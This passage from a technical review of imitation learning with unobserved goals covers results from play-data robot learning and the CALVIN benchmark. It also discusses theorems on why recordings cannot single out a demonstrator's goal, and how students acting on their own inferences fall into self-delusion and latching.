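| Same design as C-BeT, without a goal | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.77 |
| C-BeT with only one action mode | 0.62 | 0.35 | 2.74 |
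| C-BeT | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| C-BeT with human goal labels | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.75 |

The paper attributes Play-LMP's near-zero scores to tasks that last much longer than the short movements it was designed for. The difference in performance between models with one action mode and models with several confirms that there can be more than one way to reach a goal, as in the driving task, where two roads lead to the same place.

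Human labels made almost no difference because the future images already showed the student what to achieve. The result is therefore not evidence that the student inferred the goals without help.

Each kitchen demonstration completes four of seven possible tasks. If every set of four were equally common, a student that reliably completed four random tasks would complete 16/7, or about 2.3, of the requested ones on average. C-BeT's score of 2.80 is only about 0.5 above that baseline.

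A real robot was also trained on four and a half hours of play with a toy kitchen. The volunteers knew which objects they could use but had no assigned tasks. Given images of the desired result, C-BeT completed 24 of 50 single tasks, compared with 12 for the student without a goal. That student opened the oven in 6 of 10 trials even though it could not be given that task, so the goal image explains only part of C-BeT's 9 out of 10.

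A hindsight goal can only help with differences that the student's perception preserves. When the task was to turn a stove knob, the policy succeeded in 3 of 20 trials with a goal and 5 of 20 without one. The cause was the network that compressed the camera images. Cui and colleagues found that it couldn't distinguish the knob's positions better than chance, so the goal image gave the policy little information about which way the knob should point.

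### Language and the CALVIN benchmark

An image of the finished result is an awkward way to tell a robot what to do. Multi-context imitation learning (MCIL), which *DreamFormer* describes as a successor to Play-LMP, trains one policy on two kinds of goal. For most windows the goal is the last state, and for about 1% it is an instruction that someone wrote after the recording. The policy can learn movement from all the windows. It can learn what instructions mean from the labeled ones, where a person has interpreted the behavior for it.

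*CALVIN* (2021) turned this approach into a benchmark for robots that follow a series of written instructions. Its dataset contains about 24 hours of play in four simulated rooms, labeled A to D, which have the same kinds of fixtures but different desk colors and arrangements. In the standard test, the student receives 1,000 chains of five instructions, and a chain ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain, out of 5.

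*DreamFormer* collects the results of several methods. The table adds results from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a large model that uses images and instructions to control robots.

| Student | Trained and tested in room D | Trained in A, B and C, tested in D |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning without plans | 1.11 | – |
| MCIL | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| HULC | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| *DreamFormer* | 2.52 | 1.30 |
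| GR-1 | – | 3.06 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | – | 4.75 |

The first four train on all the play and train their vision networks only on CALVIN's images. HULC, a successor to MCIL, chooses from a set of discrete plans and learns to match instructions with videos. DreamFormer keeps Play-LMP's recognition and proposal networks but changes how the policy learns. It first trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens after an action. This step requires no goals, because the drawer responds to a pull the same way whatever the operator wants. The policy then practices inside the world model and receives a reward for staying close to the recorded events.

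In an ablation, the researchers replaced this reward with behavioral cloning on the same imagined episodes, and the score in room D fell from 2.44 to 1.70. *PlayWorld* (2026) also trains world models on play, but the robot plays autonomously. Play is useful for training world models even if nobody can tell what goal the player had.

DreamFormer did about twice as well as HULC in Room D, where it had not trained. The room looks different and has its fixtures in other places, but the tasks are still familiar, such as opening a drawer or moving a block. The result is therefore evidence of transfer to new surroundings rather than to new goals.

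Xiaomi-Robotics-0 comes close to the maximum, scoring 4.80 when training included room D. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) reran the released model in the harder setting and obtained 4.73. But this model receives an instruction for every task. It was pretrained on about 200 million time steps of robot recordings and more than 80 million image-and-text examples.

High CALVIN scores therefore no longer show how much a student can learn from unlabeled play. According to DreamFormer's comparison, GR-1 and the other pretrained models it covers were trained only on the labeled 1% of CALVIN's data. *Chain of World* (2026) also uses only the demonstrations with written descriptions. *Alignment-Guided Flow Transformer for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Learning* (2026) lists one competitor's use of play data as additional supervision, although CALVIN consists of play. *StructRL* (2026) goes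 beyond imitation, using reinforcement learning to raise a model's score from 3.84 completed instructions per chain to 4.78.

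## Can a student predict every demonstrator without representing a goal?

Low prediction loss doesn't show how a student makes its predictions. For example, suppose a room has a door in the middle of the south wall, food in the northwest corner (on the left as one enters) and water in the northeast corner (on the right). Each recorded episode contains two trips by the same demonstrator, who enters through the door each time and takes three diagonal steps to the food or the water. Half the demonstrators want food on both trips and half want water, but the recordings don't label their goals.

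Three students could learn to predict these recordings in different ways:

- The route student stores two routes, six steps to the left and six to the right, and an index for the one in use. The first step sets the index.
- The drift student keeps a tally of left steps minus right steps and predicts more of the same.
- The goal student estimates whether the demonstrator wants food or water, finds that object in the picture and works out the shortest way there.

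All three students give each side 50% at the first step, for a loss of 1 bit, and then predict the other five steps perfectly. The earlier derivation of the loss shows that no student can do better, because nothing before the first step indicates the goal. More recordings from this room will not distinguish the students, since they assign the same probability to every action that occurs in it.

### Swapping the food and the water

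Suppose an experimenter swaps the two objects after the first trip while the demonstrator watches. A demonstrator who went left for food will now go right. The goal student predicts this because its prediction depends on where the food is now. The route student and the drift student predict another trip to the left, where the water now is. If they give left a probability of 99%, each has a loss of 6.6 bits on the first step of the second trip, compared with about 0.01 bits for an equally confident goal student.

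If the swap happens before the first trip, food seekers go right twice and water seekers go left twice. All three students start at 50/50 and predict every step after the first correctly. The goal student now interprets a walk to the right as a search for food, but it makes the same predictions as the others. The students' predictions differ only when evidence about the goal has to carry over from one layout to another.

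The demonstrator also has to notice the swap. A demonstrator who missed it would go left again, and the route student would predict this correctly. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, objects sometimes changed places outside a simulated agent's field of view, and the agent's next action was then the same as if nothing had moved. The observer network learned to account for this, so it had to keep track of what the agent had seen as well as the agent's goal.

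### Moving the objects during training

In this version, a coin toss decides which corner gets the food in both training and testing. The table gives the lowest loss, in bits per episode, that each student can reach, assuming the route and drift students ignore the objects and start afresh on each trip when that helps.

| When the layout may change | Route | Drift | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
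| Between episodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before every trip | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a new toss before every trip, the direction of the first trip doesn't help predict the direction of the second unless the student also uses where the food was. The route and drift students therefore lose another bit at the start of the second trip. The goal student loses nothing there because it has already inferred the demonstrator's goal.

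Many datasets resemble the middle row, because each demonstrator appears in only one layout. Even if the objects could be anywhere in the room, a student could predict a single trip by checking which object the demonstrator is approaching, without distinguishing food from water. Distinguishing them would help if one goal were more common than the other. If 90% of demonstrators wanted food, a student that could recognize food would have a loss of 0.47 bits on the first step instead of 1 bit.

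Mixing goals in a fixed layout leaves the goal and the route confounded, because each goal corresponds to exactly one route. Adding more goals wouldn't change this as long as the objects didn't move.

Machine learning researchers call a student's reliance on such a coincidence "shortcut learning." *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces it to datasets whose parts each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

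### Swap tests on infants, imitators and robots

Developmental psychologists have used the swap test on infants. In a 1998 study by Woodward, infants aged five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, which suggests they had expected it to reach for the same toy rather than return to the same place.

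*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) gave neural networks a similar test. A network saw eight trials in which a simple shape moved to the same one of two objects, which stayed in roughly the same places. The objects then swapped places, and the network passed if a move to the same object was less surprising under its predictions than a move to the same place. Chance was 50%. One behavioral cloning model scored 26.3% because it had learned the shape's preferred place. A second behavioral cloning model scored 48.3%, and a model that predicted video frames scored 47.6%. These two mostly ignored the preference and predicted a move to the nearer object in about 70% of trials.

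The training data did distinguish objects from places. In 10,000 episodes, an agent consistently chose the same one of two objects as their locations varied, but both objects were right next to the agent. Another 10,000 episodes showed agents moving across the room to a single object. To pass the test, a network had to combine what it learned from both sets of episodes. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the longer sequences in the test may have been the obstacle.

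Giving a student the goal doesn't prevent it from storing a route either. LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks discussed earlier, has 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies that receive a written instruction for every task and scored over 90% on the standard version. When the researchers moved the target object, the policies reached for its old location, and when the researchers removed it, the policies still tried to grasp it. They also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In a related test from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the instruction named a different object in the same scene, but the policies still did the original task.

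In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated new training demonstrations with the objects and furniture randomly moved and rotated. They then ran the LIBERO-PRO test that swaps the positions of pairs of objects. On three of the four task sets, their policy succeeded in 53%, 51% and 94% of trials, compared with at most 20% for any earlier model. The policy also received a list of object positions from a separate vision network, so the new layouts may not explain all of the improvement. Shuffling those positions while leaving the camera images unchanged reduced success on one task set from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that the policy used them.

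Even when the layout varies, other features can still coincide with the goal. If the food is always red, a student can learn to predict walks to the red object, and rearranging the room won't show that it is tracking color rather than food. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colors or textures, and they suspect that this explains their policy's weak result on one set of tasks with altered objects.

### Why the data cannot single out the hidden factors

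Three groups of mathematical results describe different aspects of this problem more generally, but none shows that a student that predicts well must lack a representation of the goal.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider data produced by two or more independent, continuous latent variables, so that their joint density is p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · …. They prove that infinitely many one-to-one functions f turn these variables into new ones with exactly the same distribution, even though every new variable depends on every old one. (Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j.)

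For example, let z₁ be how strongly a demonstrator prefers food to water and z₂ how fast the demonstrator walks. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, the same is true of the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. With a suitable decoder, a student that uses the mixtures as its code can predict every recording as well as one that uses z₁ and z₂, even though neither number in its code is the preference.

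A student that uses the mixtures loses no information, because adding them and dividing by √2 gives back the preference. The theorem therefore shows that the training loss alone can't make a student store the goal separately from everything else. The theorem does not cover a single goal with two values, such as food or water. Locatello and colleagues stress that learning separate factors may work in practice if the data have a helpful structure and the method suits that structure.

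"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" describes experiments with more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets. It was hard to get models to reliably represent separate factors of the data in separate parts of their code, and the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The experiments revealed no way to identify the good models without labels. Someone who has trained a latent-variable imitator faces the same problem when deciding which part of its code, if any, represents the goal.

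### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from a demonstrator's behavior. The reward function assigns a number to each step and represents what the demonstrator wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is always zero makes every behavior optimal.

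Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains undetermined with unlimited data. If a demonstrator uses all the optimal actions and no others, the policy determines the reward only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same in every state. A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more, provided that costlier mistakes are rarer according to a known formula. Two kinds of change then remain invisible. One redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The other, called potential shaping, replaces the reward R with

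R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, Φ is any function that gives each state a number (zero for states that end the episode), and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on one tile in the middle of the room and zero elsewhere. Stepping onto the tile earns an extra 9 points. Stepping off it one step later loses 10 points, which is a loss of 9 when discounted to the time of arrival, so the two cancel. The new reward function makes the tile look desirable, but the demonstrator has no more reason to go there than before.

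Recordings, unlike a complete policy, also place no constraint on rewards in situations that the demonstrator could not reach. If the room never changes, the demonstrator cannot reach a room with the food on the right, so "reach the food" and "reach the northwest corner" fit the recordings equally well. Observing behavior in several environments, such as rooms with the food in different places, can reduce this ambiguity.

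Skalse and colleagues consider a reward that may depend on the next state, and a learning method that can't detect when reward is redistributed among an action's possible outcomes. If a new environment changes the action's outcome probabilities, even if only in some states, the action's average learned reward in those states can take any value. The learned reward may therefore give no guidance about what the demonstrator would want there.

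None of this harms prediction in the training environment, where all the remaining reward functions imply the same behavior. The theorems also assume data from one reward function at a time, whereas a student trained on mixed recordings first has to work out which demonstrators share a reward function.

### Simplicity does not separate wants from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior need not be the right one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes any biases. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function can fit any policy.

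They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few extra lines can turn a program for π into a program for an absurd pair. In one such pair, the planner ignores its reward and always outputs π. In another, the reward is 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy.

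Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimize it instead of maximizing it also adds very little to the length of the description. So describing a person who skillfully seeks food takes about as much code as describing a person who hates food but plans so badly that they always walk straight to it. These results hold for reasonable programming languages, since one could invent a language that gives any chosen pair of planner and reward a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture.

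The food seeker and the perverse food hater behave the same in every layout, so an observer can't tell them apart by moving the food, and a student that predicts one also predicts the other. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so their result is about interpreting good predictions and doesn't limit a student's ability to make them. The ambiguity would matter if someone wanted to extract the demonstrator's goal and have a better planner pursue it.

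The simplest predictor could also still use goals, given this result. If the shortest program for predicting food seekers works by locating the food, then the planner that ignores its reward still contains that program, so it represents the food even though its official reward function is zero.

### When storing routes becomes too expensive

The argument that a student represents the goal depends on how much it would have to store otherwise. In the small room, a student without a goal representation can make the same predictions as the goal student by using a table. The table gives a predicted direction for each combination of the first trip's layout, the direction taken on that trip, and the second trip's layout. Each of these three has two possibilities, so the table has eight entries.

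A room with ten objects of different kinds and 20 possible places, one object per place, has 20!/10!, or about 670 billion, possible arrangements. A table with one route for each goal in each arrangement needs about 6.7 trillion entries. A student that can recognize the ten objects and knows a route from the door to each of the 20 places needs to learn only 30 items. If the demonstrators can start anywhere and the walls can move, the stored routes stop working too, and the student needs to know more generally how to get from one place to another.

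Training loss alone does not penalize a table that fits in the network. But no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the 670 billion arrangements, so a student relying on a table would fail on almost every new recording. When each training episode has a new layout, the student faces this problem throughout training. How many goals this takes in practice is an empirical question.

*Machine Theory of Mind* is good evidence for this case. Its worlds were 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four kinds of object in random places, so a route from one world was of little use in the next. The observer had to compress an agent's past behavior into a short list of numbers. Nothing in the training required the list to describe rewards. But when the researchers limited it to two numbers, agents with the same favorite object got similar numbers, even when the observer predicted only the next action.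 Since the objects were placed at random, the list could not have been a record of locations.

The network's predictions also depended on how much effort an agent had made to reach an object. In one experiment, the researchers gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents usually took the nearest object. After a single episode in which an agent walked a long way to an object, the network confidently predicted that the agent would seek that object again. If the agent had taken the closest object, the prediction was less confident, since the agent might have had no strong preference. A student that only recorded which object the agent had reached would have made the same prediction in both cases.

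In a harder experiment, the agents were trained neural networks of three types. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some could see and remember. The observer needed more than two numbers to encode each agent, and with eight the researchers had difficulty finding any structure in the code. They then added a penalty on the information in the code, like the one in a CVAE. With the penalty, two of the numbers reflected the agent's type, two reflected its favorite object, and four went unused. For blind agents, which couldn't see the objects, the code indicated no favorite.

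This comes close to separating an agent's goal from how it behaves, even for agents new to the observer. But the observer could make its predictions without a representation that separated the two so cleanly. The separation appeared only after the researchers changed the training method, which is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Gandhi and colleagues tested networks with a similar design, and these failed when the test combined preferences and walking in a way that their training had not.

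### What competence at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems to show that the student must have rich internal knowledge. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can reach every state from every other, and the probabilities of what happens after each action stay fixed. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.

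Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines the probability P of each outcome of each action with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), for n greater than 1.

If an outcome has a probability of ½ and δ is 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.07 for sequences of 101. The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. An agent that reliably succeeds has to pick the alternative more likely to work, so its first move shows which one that is. With enough well-chosen goals, these choices can be used to estimate the probability.

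The result does not apply to agents that only have to achieve goals in a single action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The result can still apply to an imitator that predicts one action at a time, because it depends on which goals the resulting policy can achieve, not on the length of each prediction.

The method was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment,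 which makes the result more relevant to imitators that output probabilities.

In the food-and-water room, the theorem is relevant to how the goal student finds a way to the food, provided the student can reach a wide range of goals. It does not apply to how the student decides that a demonstrator wants food, because the agents in the theorem receive their goals as input. Low loss on recordings from one fixed room also does not establish the broad competence that the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues add that the policy encodes a model of the environment but that the agent need not use it to plan.

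They compare their result with planning, which derives behavior from a goal and a model of the environment, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from behavior and a model. Their method derives the model from behavior and a goal. A student trained on unlabeled recordings has only the behavior, so it may have to learn about the goal and the environment at the same time.

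## What happens when the student acts on its own inference?

A student that only watches can treat every action in its history as the choice of someone who knew the goal. Once the student starts acting, its history also includes actions it chose without knowing the goal. If it still updates its posterior in the same way, it treats its own guesses as evidence and becomes increasingly certain of whatever it happened to do first. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It is also called latching, because the student tends to repeat its last action. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* cites driving projects that had this problem with steering, braking and acceleration.

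*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. In recordings of these drivers, high speed is a good sign of a dry road. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast could then take its own speed as a sign that there is no ice. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the general problem as a difference between two distributions. The recordings show which observations and actions go together when the demonstrator chooses the actions. If a hidden variable caused that pattern, the pattern may disappear when the student chooses them.

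### A prize, a frog and a guess

In Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, the expert always opens the box with the prize. Let θ be the number of that box and a the number of the box that the expert opens. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize, so an observer who sees the expert open box 1 can calculate

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The observer then predicts the prize with certainty, and this is right in every recording.

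When the student has to choose a box, it has no information about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert's overall record and opens each box with probability ½. If it opens box 1, the same formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, although the real chance is ½. The formula would give the same result for box 2 if the student had opened that one.

The formula fails because it assumes that the choice depended on θ. The student's choice had the same probability, ½, wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

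P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks an intervention, which is an action set by something other than its usual causes. The action therefore gives no evidence about those causes. The student can still learn from the action's result, and in this example it learns everything as soon as the box is open.

### When a failure counts in favor

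Over a longer episode, let oᵢ be what the student observes after action aᵢ. The posterior for someone watching the demonstrator is

p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) · p(a₁ | θ) · p(o₁ | θ, a₁) · p(a₂ | θ) · p(o₂ | θ, a₂) · …,

and the posterior for someone acting without knowing θ is

p(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) · p(o₁ | θ, a₁) · p(o₂ | θ, a₂) · ….

The second formula leaves out the probabilities of the actions. In both cases, the student then mixes the demonstrators' policies according to the posterior.

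Ortega and colleagues show the difference with a five-armed bandit, a row of five levers, called arms, with unknown payoffs. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose the student pulls arm 3. The table shows how the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other single arm, change.

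| Result of the pull | Action counted as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| No payout | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

The student's confidence in an arm rises every time it pulls that arm, whether or not it wins. A loss on arm 3, for example, is evidence against that arm, but a demonstrator is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, so the evidence from the pull outweighs the evidence from the loss.

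In one of Ortega and colleagues' 20-round runs, a student of this kind pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and 15 of the rounds gave no reward. Only one of their three runs with this method settled on the best arm. In three runs where the student treated past actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

### Two thousand steps on the wrong arm

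*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* repeats the five-armed test, varying how often the demonstrator pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback after a pull is false. The student sees only this feedback, not its reward. The researchers tested many combinations of the two error rates, with 100 trials each, and checked whether the student still made more mistakes than the demonstrator after 2,000 steps.

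The students that treated their actions as interventions matched the demonstrator in every case except where the feedback was as random as a coin toss, which no method can learn from. Those that counted their actions as evidence matched the demonstrator in some cases. In the others, they picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so they were right in one episode out of five.

A slight change in either the demonstrator's error rate or the feedback's could determine whether a student stuck on a wrong arm escapes. The student's own pulls raise the odds of that arm, while the feedback tends to lower them. If the demonstrator errs 40% of the time, the two effects balance on average when about 14% of the feedback is false. If the demonstrator errs 20% of the time, they balance at about 6%. If less of the feedback is false than this, the student eventually escapes, but if more is false, it can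 stay on the wrong arm indefinitely.

These students used the exact formulas, so the test doesn't show what a trained network would do. Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network by ordinary behavioral cloning on Ortega and colleagues' version of the bandit, with an unlimited supply of demonstrations. The network closely matched the formula in which actions count as evidence, so it predicted the demonstrator well but played the bandit poorly. Better training would not have helped, because the network had already learned the behavior that minimizes the training loss.

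The study that ran the 2,000-step test also trained students to control simulated robots. In one task, a robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that the demonstrator knew. The student could observe only whether the robot was above or below that speed. A cloning student performed worse on average when it also received the last five steps as input. The same happened with Ant, a four-legged robot whose student received the target speed only at step 200. The comparison used only four training runs per method.

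According to Vuorio and colleagues, the damage depends on where the evidence about the hidden variable comes from. It is greatest when the demonstrator acts almost deterministically in a noisy environment, and small when the demonstrator is erratic and the environment's responses are informative. But a goal is easiest to infer when the demonstrator heads straight for it, so the recordings where goal inference helps most can also be the most misleading once the student acts.

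### When committing at random is harmless

So far, θ has been a fact about the world, such as where the prize is, but the demonstrators in the room with food and water differed only in what they wanted. A student entering this room has no reason to prefer either side, so it steps left half the time. If it counts a step left as evidence that it wants food, it keeps going left and reaches the food. Over many trips, it walks straight to the food half the time and straight to the water the other half, like the demonstrators.

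More generally, a student that samples each action from a perfect prediction reproduces the distribution of the recordings, provided the environment responds to it as it did to the demonstrators. This is because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A preference for food doesn't change how the floor responds to actions, so the condition is met. The condition fails for the prize, because every box in the recordings contained a prize when the expert opened it, while the student finds a frog half the time.

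Treating actions as interventions would make the student worse in the food-and-water room. Nothing in the room indicates a preference, so the posterior would stay at 50/50 and the student would in effect choose a new goal at every step. It would take all three steps toward the same side in only a quarter of its trips. The student would avoid this by drawing a goal once and keeping it for the whole trip, as InfoGAIL does with its code.

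Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal order. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the student would be right to become certain of the prize's location after choosing a box. A student with no preference of its own is in a similar position, because its first step can decide which goal it pursues.

Now suppose someone wants either food or water, and the student doesn't know which. Its first step is still a guess, but this time the guess can be wrong. The demonstrators, who knew what people wanted, went the right way 99% of the time. People object to 90% of wrong choices and 10% of right ones. The student steps toward the food and the person objects. If the student started with even odds and counts its own step as evidence, the odds of food rise to 99 to 1 after the step and fall to 11 to 1 after the objection. If it treats the step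 as an intervention, only the objection counts, and the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of water.

The recordings can look the same in both cases, because they show people walking to food or water but not whether the student will be free to choose when it acts. A taxi student may need both rules at once. It can pick a lane at random and stay in it, but it can't infer the passenger's address from its own first turn. Someone who knows what the hidden variable stands for has to decide which rule applies.

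### Asking for a good outcome

Giving the student a goal doesn't remove the problem if something else is still hidden. Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it can reveal false information about the task. For example, suppose a drawer is sometimes locked and the demonstrators can tell when. The drawer was unlocked in every recording that ends with it open. So a student trained with hindsight goals and then told to open the drawer will act as if it were unlocked.

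*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in which the hidden variable is the kind of player who will make the later moves. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose.

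If the recorded players choose at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and only a third of winning games start with a diamond. A model trained on these games and asked for a winning one will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play perfectly after a diamond. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the next two.

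Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many states and moves, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy, as long as the original players sometimes tried every move.

### Language models that read their own output

A language model can make the same mistake, because its earlier words become part of its input. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

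In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) described a ten-armed bandit in text to Google's Gemma 2 models to test whether they would repeat the most frequent action. The text included a history of random pulls, with the last pull repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm in 96% of cases, even if its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14% of cases, but it had a different weakness. It stuck with the best arm it had tried and left others untested. The researchers suspect that the repetition comes from supervised pretraining and compare it to latching in behavioral cloning.

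The same researchers also trained the small model to imitate UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses arms by a formula based on earlier results. The student performed about as well as UCB itself. It could see everything that UCB used, so no hidden variable linked the demonstrator's actions to the results. The result fits the rule in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that cloning can match an expert in such cases but loses its guarantee when the expert had inputs that the imitator lacks.

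Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task with no hidden facts. At each turn, the model looked up a number in a list it had received and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and using a larger model didn't reduce the effect.

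Wrong totals may be evidence about the writer, though they give no information about the numbers in the list. Text that contains many arithmetic mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model trained to predict text may continue making them. The hidden variable here would be the demonstrator's skill. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar explanation and found that models that reason before answering were not affected.

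*Pigeonholing* (2026) examines whether earlier wrong answers affect a model less on problems it otherwise answers accurately. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the rank correlation between accuracy with and without earlier wrong answers was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a different set of problems, the correlation was 0.73 after two.

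### Asking the demonstrator

The most direct remedy is to let the student act during training and ask the demonstrator what they would have done. In Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, the student predicts the demonstrator's action and then takes its own. The demonstrator, who knows θ, names the right action, and the loss depends on the probability the student's prediction gave that action. Only the student's own action goes into its history. Because the student chose that action without knowing θ, it learns not to treat the action as evidence about θ.

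In DAgger, an older method, the demonstrator also supplies the right action for situations the student has reached. Its original purpose was to teach students to recover after drifting from the recorded situations. Vuorio and colleagues tested it on three simulated control tasks with hidden information. In each task, the student trained with DAgger quickly approached the performance of a student that had received the information.

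Recordings can't replace these answers. If the student opens box 2 but the recording shows the expert opening box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 2. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't solve this, however many recordings are collected, because the prize may have been in a different place.

The method takes up the demonstrator's time, and Shao and colleagues note that in many fields no expert is available to answer. The method also assumes that θ is something to find out. In the food-and-water room, the method would teach the student to ignore its own earlier steps, so the student would wander between the food and the water.

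### Practicing in the environment

Methods such as GAIL, in which the student practices in the environment, need no further answers from the demonstrator. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* proves that such methods can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance if the history reveals enough about the hidden variable and the student can learn to use that information. The corresponding bound for behavioral cloning adds up errors over the whole episode, including early errors that a student that doesn't know the goal can hardly avoid.

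The practical results are weaker. Vuorio and colleagues found that GAIL did better than ordinary cloning at landing a simulated spacecraft but worse on HalfCheetah and Ant, even with four times as much data per training step as the other methods. It also failed on the bandit. They explain that the bandit's demonstrator chooses partly at random, while a policy that always makes the same choice can maximize GAIL's reward.

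Practice can also correct a student's predictions without giving it the missing information. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and the other five varied in a way that only the experts knew. The model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, reduced a measure of this false expectation from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

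After reinforcement learning on bandits, Schmied and colleagues' small model chose the most frequent arm 35% of the time, down from 70%, when that arm had been repeated at most ten times. The rate stayed high after many repetitions. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB often outperformed UCB, but could give up on an arm too soon after a few bad results. Such training may therefore make a model less prone to committing too early to a frequent arm, but more prone to rejecting an arm too early.

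### Learning the inference separately

Vuorio and colleagues' own method keeps behavioral cloning but trains a separate network to infer the hidden variable. First, the student explores the environment, and the network learns to infer a code from how it responds. The student has no access to the true θ while exploring, so its actions can't reveal it. The network then assigns codes to the demonstrator's recordings, and a policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given the code. When the student acts, it alternates between updating the code and choosing an action.

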